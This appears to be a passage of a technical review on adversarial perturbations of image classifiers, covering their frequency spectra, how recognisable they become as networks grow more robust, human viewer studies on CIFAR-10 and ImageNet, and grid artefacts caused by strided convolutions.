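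Looking noisy, being random and being high-frequency are three different properties. A one-pixel checkerboard has the highest frequency a 32-pixel image can hold, but it is regular. Heavily blurred static is random but low-frequency, and it looks like clouds. An adversarial perturbation can look like static even though the network's gradient determines nearly all of it, apart from any remnant of the random start.

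### Filtering a perturbation

A spectrum shows how much of a perturbation lies at each frequency, but not which frequencies fool the network. To find those, researchers filter the perturbation. They transform it to the frequency domain, set the coefficients outside a chosen band to zero, transform it back and add the result to the original photograph. If the network's accuracy falls nearly as far as it did with the whole perturbation, that band is enough to fool the network.

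A low-pass filter with radius 8 leaves a flat-spectrum perturbation with 44% of its L2 length, while the complementary high-pass filter leaves it with 90%. The high-frequency part could then do more damage just because it is twice as large. A fair test would use bands with equal numbers of coefficients, or rescale both parts to the same length.

Researchers can also restrict the attack to a frequency band while computing the perturbation. This shows whether the network has any weaknesses in that band, including ones that ordinary PGD did not use, whereas filtering a finished perturbation shows which frequencies that perturbation depends on.

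### Convolutional networks and transformers on CIFAR-10

In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared four convolutional designs with three vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and let the patches exchange information. They attacked CIFAR-10 test images with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. Then they applied a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, to the ordinary images and the adversarial examples, and gradually widened it to let more frequencies through.

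When the filter passed only low frequencies, the standard convolutional networks did about equally well on ordinary and adversarial images. As it let through higher frequencies, their accuracy on the adversarial images rose to a peak of around 40%, then fell to 0.0%. The transformers' accuracy on these images began to fall at lower frequencies, and the gap between ordinary and adversarial images was already 10 to 20 percentage points when the filter passed only low frequencies. Chen and colleagues conclude that attacks work through middle and high frequencies on convolutional networks, and through low and middle frequencies on transformers.

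This test filters the photograph along with the perturbation, which makes the low-frequency results hard to interpret. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, measured how much blurring alone hurts a standard CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. Its accuracy on unattacked images fell from 94.43% to 17.93% when they kept only the lowest 8 by 8 block of coefficients. A network this close to chance has little accuracy left to lose, so the absence of a gap doesn't show that low-frequency perturbations are harmless. If transformers cope better with blur, they would show a larger gap for that reason alone.

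Chen and colleagues also ran a test without this problem. They combined the low frequencies of an adversarial example with the high frequencies of the original photograph, and vice versa. Because the Fourier transform is linear, this is equivalent to filtering the perturbation and leaving the photograph intact. The middle and high frequencies of the perturbation accounted for most of the attack's effect on a standard ResNet-18, while the low and middle frequencies did on an adversarially trained one. The paper plots these results without giving exact figures and covers only the ResNet-18s in this test, so its claim about transformers rests on the weaker test.

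Huang and colleagues filtered perturbations to keep either a low-frequency or a high-frequency band of equal size. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, either band could reduce accuracy to almost zero if it was wide enough, but the high-frequency band lowered accuracy more at the same width. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which has 64 by 64 images, the low-frequency band had the larger effect.

Chen and colleagues also divided the average spectrum of adversarial examples by that of the original photographs and found the difference concentrated at high frequencies. White noise would produce much the same result. If photographs have an amplitude of 100 at a low frequency and 1 at a high frequency, a perturbation with an amplitude of 2 at both can change the low-frequency amplitude by at most 2% and the high-frequency amplitude by up to 200%.

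### The dispute over high frequencies

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes et al., 2019) ran PGD on the CIFAR-10 test set and averaged the spectra of the successful perturbations. For a standard network, the energy was spread evenly over all frequencies. The paper calls these perturbations higher in frequency only relative to photographs, whose energy lies mostly at low frequencies. Perturbations of an adversarially trained network were concentrated at low frequencies, with spectra like those of photographs.

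Yin and colleagues then added single waves to the images, with an L2 norm of 4, far above the usual budget of 0.5. The standard network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. They took this to explain why removing high frequencies, for example with JPEG compression, had failed as a defence. An attacker who can't use high frequencies can search for errors at lower ones.

Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, argued that the view of adversarial perturbations as high-frequency came from studying too few datasets. They used a close relative of the Fourier transform to measure which frequencies in a perturbation affect a network's output most. On CIFAR-10, these were high frequencies for standard networks and lower ones for adversarially trained networks. On Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet, they were low to middle frequencies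 for both kinds of training. When the researchers restricted attacks to single frequencies, high frequencies worked best against the standard CIFAR-10 network and low frequencies worked best against the adversarially trained one.

Maiya and colleagues found that the difference between datasets remained when they replaced the ResNet-18 with a VGG-16, used L2 attacks, or shrank the larger images. They concluded that the frequency of adversarial examples depends on the dataset. Their CIFAR-10 spectra look more tilted towards high frequencies than Yin's, but they measured a gradient rather than the finished perturbation. They also displayed the spectra with histogram equalisation, which stretches contrast to make small differences visible, so the pictures don't show how large the tilt was.

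On ImageNet, Shao, Shi and colleagues found that architecture matters too (*On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, 2021). They generated PGD perturbations, filtered them, and added them back to the photographs. The table gives accuracy for a perturbation budget of 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.6/255.

| Network | Unaltered images | Low frequencies kept | High frequencies kept | Whole perturbation |
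|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50-32x4d (convolutional) | 77.6% | 59.0% | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 75.7% | 55.8% | 33.4% | 0.9% |
| ViT-L/16 (larger transformer) | 79.2% | 50.2% | 47.5% | 1.8% |
| ViT-B/16-Res (convolutional layers, then a transformer) | 84.0% | 79.0% | 7.3% | 0.1% |

The low and high columns aren't comparable because the low band held 32 by 32 of the 224 by 224 coefficients, about 2%, while the high band held 192 by 192, about 73%. Comparisons within a column are fairer. The high-frequency part did much less damage to the two pure transformers than to the convolutional network, but putting convolutional layers in front of a transformer removed most of that advantage. A perturbation limited to the low band's 2% of coefficients still lowered the larger transformer's accuracy by 29 points. Shao and colleagues didn't use filters when they attacked CIFAR-10 networks,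 so these figures can't be carried over to 32-pixel images.

*Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) still described the findings on high and low frequencies as contradictory. Much of the contradiction disappears once the dataset, the network and the kind of test are specified. For example, a finished perturbation can depend mainly on high frequencies even though an attack restricted to low frequencies also succeeds. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), which tested networks that process images together with text, PGD at 8/255 succeeded 79.0% of the time when restricted to low frequencies and 82.3% when restricted to high ones.

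### Why the spectrum changes

The first step of an L2 attack has the same spectrum as the loss gradient, apart from overall strength. The gradient's coefficient for a wave measures how fast the loss can rise when an attacker adds a little of that wave. The spectrum of a small perturbation therefore shows how sensitive the network is to each frequency near one photograph, so anything that changes that sensitivity also changes the spectrum.

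The dataset determines which frequencies are useful for classification. Maiya and colleagues trained networks on images from which they had randomly removed 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies. Accuracy on ordinary images dropped by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on Tiny ImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. CIFAR-10 networks can evidently classify images well using the remaining, finer content. That content is faint in photographs, so networks need large weights to use it, as in the earlier two-value example. This would explain why the perturbations contain so much fine speckle.

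Adversarial training penalizes a network for relying on faint content, and the perturbations shift to lower frequencies. But a network that relies on low frequencies isn't necessarily robust. Huang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 in the standard way on CIFAR-10 images that kept only the lowest 16 by 16 frequency coefficients, a quarter of the total. They compared it with a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-18. The first three numeric columns show accuracy on unattacked images.

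| Training | Lowest 8 by 8 kept | Lowest 16 by 16 kept | Unfiltered | Under 20-step PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.93% | 46.71% | 94.43% | 0.0% |
| Standard, on low-pass images | 45.29% | 91.45% | 92.03% | 0.05% |
| Adversarial | 57.82% | 78.63% | 81.98% | 51.69% |

The network trained on low-pass images gained almost nothing from higher frequencies, and its perturbations shifted to low frequencies too. This shift counts against the idea that the dataset alone determines the spectrum, since all three networks were trained for the same task on versions of the same photographs. PGD still succeeded against the low-pass network almost every time, which counts against a suggestion by Chen and colleagues that filtering out middle and high frequencies makes convolutional networks less vulnerable. Their filter removed perturbations from an attack that didn't account for the filter.

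Yin and colleagues suggested that adversarially trained networks may have meaningful gradients because those gradients favour low frequencies. The network trained on low-pass images could help test this. If the hypothesis is right, its perturbations should be easier to recognise than ordinary static, even though the network is not robust. Huang and colleagues printed some of these perturbations in false colour but did not ask people what they saw.

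In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) trained a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 on the internal features of a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. PGD perturbations of this classifier had less high-frequency content than those of a standard network and resembled those of an adversarially trained one. The classifier was more robust to small perturbations than the standard network, but it still needed adversarial training to reach competitive robustness.

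The spectrum also depends on the attack method. A sign step turns a smooth wave into flat bands with sharp edges, which moves about 19% of a single-cycle wave's energy to higher frequencies. Maiya and colleagues note that, because of this leakage, their L-infinity attacks did not stay strictly within the chosen band, while their L2 attacks did. The attack in *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) changes the compressed code that a decoder network turns into an image, instead of changing pixels directly. On 100 images, its perturbations were much more concentrated at low frequencies than those of attacks that follow the gradient pixel by pixel.

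### What the amplitudes leave out

Averaging the spectra of thousands of perturbations can reveal a weak tilt toward low or high frequencies, or a faint regularity that no viewer would notice (a repeating grid produces isolated peaks). The result also doesn't depend on how much the perturbations are amplified for viewing. But the usual spectrum discards the phases, which shapes depend on. Randomising the phases of a ship's outline while keeping every amplitude makes the ship disappear but leaves the spectrum unchanged.

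The amplitudes also omit a perturbation's position. Shifting a perturbation sideways, with pixels wrapping around from one edge to the other, changes only the phases. In Park and colleagues' test on larger photographs, ordinary perturbations lost their effect when shifted far enough, so two perturbations can have identical amplitudes even though only one fools the network.

Yin and colleagues found a similar limit with fog. They made random noise with the same average amplitude at each frequency as an artificial fog effect, then trained a CIFAR-10 network on images containing this noise. Accuracy on images with the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%, which suggests that the amplitudes don't capture what makes fog difficult.

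The amplitudes don't show whether a pattern carries class information either. Yin and colleagues also trained networks on ImageNet photographs from which they had removed all but the high frequencies. The filtered images were nearly invisible to people until amplified, but the networks classified more than half of the filtered test images correctly. Fine speckle can therefore contain a lot of information about the class. To find out whether a particular set of perturbations does, researchers need a test such as Ilyas and colleagues' retraining experiment.

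## How recognisability varies with robustness, and what people see

Adversarial training shifts a network's perturbations towards lower frequencies, and with large budgets it makes them look like objects. Most of the evidence comes from comparing one standard network with a few adversarially trained ones, which can't show how much robustness the change requires. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies between 0% and 73.71% at the standard budget of 8/255. They judged the resulting pictures themselves, whereas other researchers have shown attacked images to viewers, though mostly with other datasets or larger budgets.

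### Growing images from noise

For each class c, Salvatore and colleagues define a network's perceptual manifold as the set of all images to which the network assigns c with a probability above 90%:

PM(c) = { x : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

Any combination of 3,072 pixel values belongs to the set if it passes this test, whether or not it looks like anything. There are far too many combinations to check, so they sampled the set as follows:

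1. Fill an image with random noise, drawing each value evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Change the image in the direction that raises log p(c | x) fastest.
3. Cut off any values below 0 or above 1.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the probability of c exceeds 90%, then keep the image.

The search amounts to a targeted attack on an image of random noise, with no limit on the size of the perturbation. It failed for the dog class on one network and for the horse class on the most robust one. Salvatore and colleagues left out networks with gradient masking because sampling from them would have taken much more computation.

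The 90% threshold is harder to reach on a robust network. Robust networks usually assign the right class a probability of only 60% to 70% on test photographs they classify correctly, while standard networks often assign it 95% or more. A typical photograph of a horse therefore falls outside a robust network's "horse" set. A sample in that set must contain stronger evidence for "horse", as measured by the network, than most photographs of real horses do.

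### Counting dimensions

To measure how varied the samples are, Salvatore and colleagues used the participation ratio. They found the independent directions in which a set of images varies and measured the variance λ in each. The ratio is

d = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

It equals the number of directions if the variance is the same in all of them, and it approaches 1 if one direction dominates. With three directions, for example:

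| Variances | Participation ratio |
|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 3 |
| 10, 1, 1 | 1.4 |
| 12, 0, 0 | 1 |

For CIFAR-10, where the maximum is 3,072, they report these approximate values:

| Set of images | Participation ratio |
|---|---|
| Samples for one class, standard network | 3,060 |
| Samples for one class, most robust networks (average over classes) | 250 |
| Photographs of one class | 10 |

Across the 18 networks, the ratio fell as robust accuracy rose. Salvatore and colleagues argue that adversarial examples exist because the set of images a network assigns to a class has high dimension. If the images classified as "cat" extend in nearly every direction, some of them must lie close to any photograph of a dog. Their toy model treats the set as a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in image space. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is at least about (3,072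 − d)/6, which is 510 for d = 10, 470 for d = 250 and 2 for d = 3,060. For comparison, an attack that changes every value by the full 8/255 moves an image a squared distance of 3.

The toy model shouldn't be taken literally. It puts a 250-dimensional set far out of reach of a standard attack, yet AutoAttack still fools the most robust network on about a quarter of test photographs. (The attack has an easier task, since it only needs some wrong class to come first, not to reach 90%.)

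The figure of 3,060 also mostly reflects the noise the search started from. A sample of a million images, the largest Salvatore and colleagues used, would have a participation ratio of about 3,063 if the images were pure uniform noise. A standard network reaches 90% after a tiny change to the starting noise, and the search stops there, so the samples are still almost entirely noise. If the search had started from photographs, the same network would have produced samples that looked like photographs and probably had a far lower ratio.

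A test on CLIP, a family of networks that match images with captions, fits this interpretation. The samples for a caption of random letters had about the same dimension as those for "a photo of a bedroom". The ratio for a standard network is therefore good evidence that almost any image of static is very close to one the network confidently classifies as "cat", but it reveals little about the overall shape of the "cat" set.

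The starting noise also partly explains why Salvatore and colleagues found the lowest participation ratios in the samples that lay farthest from their starting points. Samples that have moved farther retain less of the original noise, so their ratio should drop. When Salvatore and colleagues repeated the distance measurement for the class truck, starting from photographs, the distances were similar but slightly shorter. The ratio is more informative about the robust networks, because their samples end up about as far from the starting noise as two random images are from each other.

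### From static to a recognisable horse

Salvatore and colleagues printed one sample per class for four of the networks.

| Robust accuracy | Participation ratios | Samples they found recognisable |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (standard training) | About 3,060 | None |
| 43.21% | From 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | None |
| 60.04% | 307 (dog), 289 (horse) | Dog, horse |
| 71.07% | 140 (horse), 133 (dog), 80 (deer) | Horse, dog, deer |

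So a network can withstand the standard attack on more than two fifths of test images and still assign "dog" to an image that looks like static. Even the network that withstood the attack on 71.07% of test images had no recognisable sample for most classes. The recognisable samples came from the classes with the lowest participation ratios in each network, which is why Salvatore and colleagues connect low dimension with agreement between networks and people. But low dimension can't be sufficient for agreement, because a network that assigned "horse" only to slight variations of one meaningless pattern would also have a very low ratio.

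These pictures are large perturbations of the starting noise. For the sets with the lowest dimension, the average squared distance between the noise and the finished sample was about 600, or a typical change of 113 brightness levels per value. The standard budget allows 8, so these samples belong with the earlier pictures made with very large budgets.

The stopping rule probably affects the level of robust accuracy at which recognisable pictures first appear. The network with 43.21% robust accuracy was trained with a fast adversarial method that uses one attack step. Helland and VanHoudnos's network, also trained with one attack step, produced recognisable images from noise, but they always ran 2,048 steps, whereas Salvatore and colleagues stopped as soon as the network reached 90%. The two networks differ in other ways, so this is only a likely explanation. Still, the results don't establish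 a threshold between 43% and 60% at which a network's pictures become meaningful.

The samples also differ from photographs in ways that are easy to miss. The standard network's samples have a flat frequency spectrum, like the noise they start from. As robustness increases, the spectrum tilts towards low frequencies, but it never becomes as steep as that of photographs. The main directions in which the robust networks' samples vary match those of photographs only slightly better than chance.

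"Recognisable" here means recognisable to researchers who knew which class each picture was supposed to show. Finding out what other people would see requires asking them.

### Viewers and the standard budget

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test on CIFAR-10. The researchers trained a network to 73.71% robust accuracy, the RobustBench record for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in 2024, and ran AutoAttack on all 10,000 test images. The network misclassified the attacked versions of 2,629 images. Three of the researchers then assigned each of these attacked images to one of the ten classes, marked their confidence as low or high, and did the same for the original. GPT-4 also classified the attacked images.

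The three people were on average 25% less accurate on the attacked images than on the originals, and each was at least 21% less accurate. GPT-4 classified 44.12% of the attacked images correctly.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would correctly classify 90.46% of the full attacked test set. The estimate assumes that people would be right on all 7,371 images that the network got right, which the three viewers didn't see. Excluding those images, it implies that the viewers were right on about 64% of the 2,629 they did see. The estimate doesn't measure how robust people are, because the attack targeted the network, not the viewers.

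An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four judges gave its original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid, meaning that the original label no longer described what was visible. Bartoldson and colleagues divide them into two kinds:

- In a deceptive image, most of the human viewers chose the same wrong class as the network. These made up 39% of the invalid images, or about 280.
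- In an ambiguous image, the viewers could no longer make out a clear object.

The deceptive images are the strongest evidence that small perturbations can be interpretable. A change of eight brightness levels can evidently alter the edges, textures and colours of a tiny photograph enough to change what people see in it. The printed examples all turn one animal into another: a cat and a deer became birds, a bird became a deer, and a horse and another deer became dogs. The originals are much clearer, and the features of the new class aren't visible in them.

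However, only about 280 images were deceptive, which is 11% of the 2,629 that the network got wrong under attack and less than 3% of the test set. Viewers could still give the original label for most of the successful attacks on what was then the most robust network. The network also misclassified about 630 of the 2,629 images without any attack, so some of those may have been hard to identify from the start.

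Caution is also needed because only three people viewed the images, and as members of the team they knew CIFAR-10 well. They saw no perturbations from a standard network, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect comes from adversarial training. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge the small number of viewers and put some of the images in a public online quiz so that others could add to the results.

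Invalid images make robust accuracy harder to interpret, because the benchmark counts "dog" as an error even when an attack has made a horse look like a dog to most people. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the 727 invalid images, their network's robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rose to 96.46%. They also fitted curves to many training runs and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited data of perfect quality. That matches their estimate for people with the invalid images included, though both numbers depend on strong assumptions.

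The problem may also arise during training. When Bartoldson and colleagues applied the 10-step attack from their adversarial training to a test photograph of a horse, the result looked like something between a horse and a dog. A network trained on images like that would have to learn to label them "horse".

### Digits that change class

In *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*, Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2020) tried to make resemblance to the target class into a defence. If an attack can fool the network only by changing what people see as well, they argue, the result is no longer adversarial. They call such an attack deflected. Their classifier is paired with a second network that redraws each image from the features the classifier found for the class it reports. The system flags an image as an attack in any of three cases:

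- The redrawn image is too different from the input.
- The features for some other class reproduce the input better.
- The classifier assigns the redrawn image to a different class.

To escape all three checks, an attacker has to produce an image that can be redrawn convincingly as the target class. This pushes the attack towards visible features of that class, even without adversarial training.

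Qin and colleagues tested this with people on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They recruited participants online and asked them which digit was closest to the centre of each image, with no time limit. Five people labelled each of 1,500 images, which included unaltered digits and attacks with a budget of 16/255. Participants chose the target digit for 69.7% of the attacks that were computed on a substitute network, succeeded and went undetected. For successful attacks of this kind on an ordinary convolutional network, the figure was 14.3%.

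The two percentages cover only images on which all five participants agreed. The 69.7% also excludes attacks that failed or were caught, and at most 37% of the attacks computed on a substitute network fooled the classifier. Digits may also be an easy case, since a few strokes turn a 3 into an 8.

Qin and colleagues had more difficulty with CIFAR-10. They ran no human study on it and printed one chosen example per class, with a perturbation budget of 25/255, about three times the standard one. They describe features of the target class in these examples but concede that their CIFAR-10 attacks don't reliably resemble the target, although the attacked images are much harder to identify than the originals. The 69.7% was measured on house numbers, so it can't be carried over to CIFAR-10.

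### Brief views of larger photographs

Two experiments with larger photographs had better controls. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used ImageNet photographs from nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and crab. They computed perturbations using a standard ResNet-50 and three adversarially trained ones. Participants recruited online saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of the nine classes, so random guessing would be right about 11% of the time.

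The largest budget in the main experiments was an L2 norm of 30. Spread over the 150,528 values of such a photograph, it allows a typical change of about 20 brightness levels. At this budget, the results for targeted attacks were clear:

- Perturbations from two of the adversarially trained networks led participants to choose the target class about 60% of the time.
- Perturbations from the standard network had no targeted effect.
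- Mixing in a real photograph of the target class, up to the same budget, had no effect either.

The last comparison shows that perturbations from the adversarially trained networks affect people much more efficiently than simply blending in some of the target. With untargeted perturbations from one of these networks, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original class. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference, so these weren't just errors made in haste.

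Adversarial training with a larger perturbation budget did not always produce a stronger effect on people. Gaziv and colleagues trained the three networks with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. Perturbations from the budget-3 network affected people more than those from the budget-1 network. Perturbations from the budget-10 network were no more effective than those from the budget-3 network for targeted changes, and they were less effective at making people abandon the original class.

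They also started some targeted attacks from uniform noise, as Salvatore and colleagues did. Participants chose the target class 70% of the time, so people can often identify the intended class without being told what it is. But participants chose from a list of nine options, which is easier than naming the object unprompted, and the images for some target classes were often unconvincing.

Perturbations computed on standard networks can influence people too, under narrower conditions. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) computed each perturbation on ten ImageNet networks at once, each with an added layer that blurs the outer parts of the image as the human eye does. The perturbation limit was 32/255, four times the usual limit on CIFAR-10. The 38 participants saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed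 by flashes of high-contrast noise, and chose between two classes: dog or cat, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage.

A drop in accuracy alone wouldn't show much, because any strong perturbation makes a photograph harder to see. Elsayed and colleagues therefore included two controls. In one, they flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. The flipped version is just as strong and has almost the same statistics, but it no longer lines up with the image. It changed two test networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of images. This table gives the number of participants who were less accurate with the real perturbation than with each alternative.

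| Choice | Less accurate than on unaltered photographs | Less accurate than with flipped perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Dog or cat | 29 of 35 | 22 of 35 |
| Spider or snake | 19 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 21 of 32 | 23 of 32 |

In the other control, neither answer was correct. For example, participants might have to choose between dog and cat for an airplane that the attack had pushed towards "dog". If the perturbation only damaged the photograph, they should pick each answer half the time. They picked the attack's target more often than that in all three groups, so the perturbations contained some class information that people could use.

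With unlimited time, people generally still recognised the original class. In the other experiment, the standard network had no targeted effect at 200 milliseconds. Elsayed and colleagues' result may differ because they used a shorter exposure, ten networks or a different budget. They suspected that using several networks was important, and in one example the image looked less like a dog when they used fewer. This agrees with the finding that averaging over many networks makes hidden shapes visible.

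### Controls for a claim of resemblance

People can't judge every image, so researchers often use a network's score to support the claim that a perturbation resembles its target. Yang and Zhou (2026), in *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, tested whether such scores are reliable. They attacked six networks of the CLIP type, four of them adversarially trained, using photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. An attack of this kind raises the attacked network's own score for the target whether or not anyone else could recognise the target, so that score can't serve as independent evidence. Yang and Zhou added four controls:

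1. A separate network, trained differently, judges the attacked images.
2. Blends of the original photograph with a real photograph of the target class show whether this judge can detect the target at all.
3. Sixteen randomly chosen other classes show how far the attack raises scores in general.
4. A reference level, fixed before the main experiment, sets how much evidence would count as a clear result. They used the judge's average score for images that were half original and half target.

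Suppose an attack aimed at "crab" raises the judge's score for crab by 3 units relative to the other classes. If the scores for the sixteen random classes, measured the same way, rise by 1 unit on average, the evidence for crab is 3 − 1 = 2 units. Without the third control, an attack that makes every class but the original more likely would seem to have added a crab to the image.

The reference level was 5.37. The table shows the average evidence for the standard CLIP network and for the adversarially trained network that had the highest result in the main experiment.

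| Budget | Standard CLIP | Adversarially trained CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 16/255 | 0.61 | 3.16 |
| 64/255 | 0.79 | 5.24 |

Adversarially trained networks again produced perturbations with more recognisable evidence of the target, but no average reached the level of a half-and-half blend, even at eight times the standard CIFAR-10 budget. When Yang and Zhou remeasured the blend's level on other images, they got 4.65, so they regard the results closest to that level as undecided. At 4/255, the averages for all six networks were close to zero.

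The attacked network's own score for the target was a poor measure of how recognisable the target was. Standard CLIP had the highest target score after the attack, but images attacked on it showed much less independent evidence of the target than those attacked on the adversarially trained networks. Among the standard CLIP images, a larger gain in CLIP's own score was not associated with more evidence from the judge. For the adversarially trained networks, the correlation was moderate, between 0.24 and 0.51.

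Yang and Zhou did not show the images to people, and they treat evidence from a human study as a separate level of evidence that a second network can't replace. The same questions apply to the experiments with viewers.

| Experiment | Viewers | Compared standard and robust networks or defences | Check for general damage to the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvatore and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | The researchers | Yes | None, as the images started as noise |
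| Bartoldson and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Three team members | No | Whether viewers and network chose the same wrong class |
| Qin and colleagues, house numbers | Recruited online | Yes | Whether viewers chose the target |
| Gaziv and colleagues, ImageNet | Recruited online | Yes | Whether viewers chose the target, and blends with real photographs |
| Elsayed and colleagues, ImageNet | 38 participants | No, standard networks for the attack | Flipped perturbations, and trials with no correct answer |

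Neither CIFAR-10 experiment has the controls used in the two ImageNet experiments. A better test would attack the same CIFAR-10 photographs on a standard and a robust network at 8/255, with randomly chosen targets, and include the attacks that fail. Viewers from outside the team would name the class they see in each perturbation without knowing the target. Some of them would see flipped perturbations or blends with real photographs of the target class instead. The test would be fairly easy to run because the images are small and there are only ten classes.

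## Where checkerboards and blocks come from

Block patterns in a perturbation can come from how the network shrinks an image or splits it into patches, or from an attack that adds squares directly. Training can strengthen or weaken these patterns. Most published examples come from ImageNet, so the explanation for CIFAR-10 relies partly on arithmetic.

### Strided convolutions

A convolutional layer slides a small square of weights, called a kernel, across the image. At each position it multiplies the pixels under the kernel by its weights and adds up the results. The stride is the distance between one position and the next. With a stride of 2, the kernel skips every other position, so the output has half the width and height of the input.

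Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) give a minimal example. Their kernel has two rows, (1, 1) and (1, −1), and moves with stride 2 over a 16 by 16 image in which every value is 1. They add up all the outputs and compute the gradient of that sum. The kernel's positions don't overlap, so each pixel meets exactly one weight, and that weight is its gradient. The result is the kernel itself, repeated 64 times. In general, for a 2 by 2 kernel k with stride 2,

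∇x(2i + a, 2j + b) = k(a, b) · g(i, j), with a and b equal to 0 or 1,

where g(i, j) is the gradient that reaches the output at position (i, j). In the example g is 1 everywhere. In a real network g varies and many kernels add their contributions, so the grid is clear only where g changes slowly from one cell to the next.

The pattern that Herdt and colleagues call a checkerboard is a grid of isolated dark dots, one in every four pixels. Only a quarter of its energy is in a true one-pixel checkerboard, and the rest is split equally among uniform brightness, horizontal stripes and vertical stripes.

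Kernels of 3 by 3 weights are more common, and with stride 2 their positions overlap. If rows and columns count from zero and the kernel is centred on the even ones, pixels away from the image's edges fall into three groups:

| Pixel's row and column | Share of pixels | Kernel positions covering it | Weights it meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both even | 1/4 | 1 | The centre |
| One even, one odd | 1/2 | 2 | Two opposite sides |
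| Both odd | 1/4 | 4 | The four corners |

If every weight and every g is 1, the gradients are 1, 2 and 4. An L2 attack would change some pixels four times as much as others nearby. A sign step would remove this grid, because all the gradients are positive and every pixel would change by the same amount.

Overlap doesn't always produce a grid. If the kernel's rows are (1, 2, 1), (2, 4, 2) and (1, 2, 1), each pixel is multiplied by either the 4 in the centre, two 2s or four 1s, so its gradient is always 4. The visibility of the grid therefore depends on the learned weights.

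The most extreme case is a 1 by 1 kernel with stride 2. It reads one pixel in four, and the other three get no gradient through that layer. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) point out in *How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* that ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 both contain such layers. They are on some of the shortcut connections, which carry a block's input past its main convolutions. The main path usually has a 3 by 3 kernel, which still reaches the pixels that the shortcut skips. If all weights equal 1, adding the two paths gives three pixels in every four a gradient of 2 and the fourth a gradient of 4.

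In the usual CIFAR-10 version of ResNet-18, the first layer and the whole first stage have stride 1. The second, third and fourth stages each start with stride 2, which shrinks the grid of positions from 32 by 32 to 16 by 16, then 8 by 8, then 4 by 4. The patterns these strides can cause therefore repeat every 2, 4 and 8 pixels. ResNets for ImageNet have stride 2 in the first layer, directly on the pixels. On CIFAR-10 the gradient has to pass back through several stride-1 layers before it reaches the image. These layers may weaken the pattern, so one would expect it to be fainter than on ImageNet.

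### Removing the grid

In 2023, Herdt and colleagues compared two ResNet-34s with random weights to see the effect of strides before training. One was the ordinary design, and the other shrank its internal images by bilinear interpolation, which takes weighted averages of neighbouring values. They recorded each network's internal response to an image and used gradient descent to search for an input that would reproduce it. The input they recovered from the ordinary network contained noise that they attribute to the strides. The experiment reconstructs images rather than attacking a classifier, but it relies on the same input gradients.

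Their scores suggest that networks with similar strides also respond to this noise in similar ways. They reconstructed animal photographs from an early stage of a ResNet-50, using either plain gradient descent or an image generator. Then they measured how closely another network's response to each reconstruction matched its response to the original, with 1 as a perfect match. On a ResNet-34, which also has strided convolutions, gradient descent scored 0.974 and the generator 0.954. On a VGG-19, which has none, gradient descent scored 0.722 and the generator 0.801. A perturbation could also transfer between two networks partly because their strides match, regardless of which class features they share, but they didn't test this.

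The 2024 work describes methods for removing the grid from saliency maps, which show how much each position affects a network's answer. One method averages four copies of the gradient: the original, one shifted sideways by a pixel, one shifted down by a pixel, and one shifted both ways. In the 2 by 2 example, every pixel then gets (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5, so the grid disappears.

The other method replaces every strided convolution except the first with two unstrided convolutions and a bilinear step between them. Herdt and colleagues trained each replacement to imitate the original layer. The maps became smoother, and accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed, going from 73.29% to 73.12% for a ResNet-34 and from 57.89% to 57.86% for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. A network can evidently classify images about as well without most of the layers that cause the grid.

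The grid may still reflect how the network uses its input. Herdt and colleagues also deleted the positions that a map marked as most important and measured how quickly the network lost confidence. On this test, maps from the bilinear networks did 11.8% worse on average. They attribute this to strides, which make the original network depend on some pixels more than others, while the bilinear network depends on them more evenly. If so, an attack that concentrates on the pixels the original network depends on most exploits a real weakness, even though the grid is unrelated to the objects in the images.

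### Patches in vision transformers

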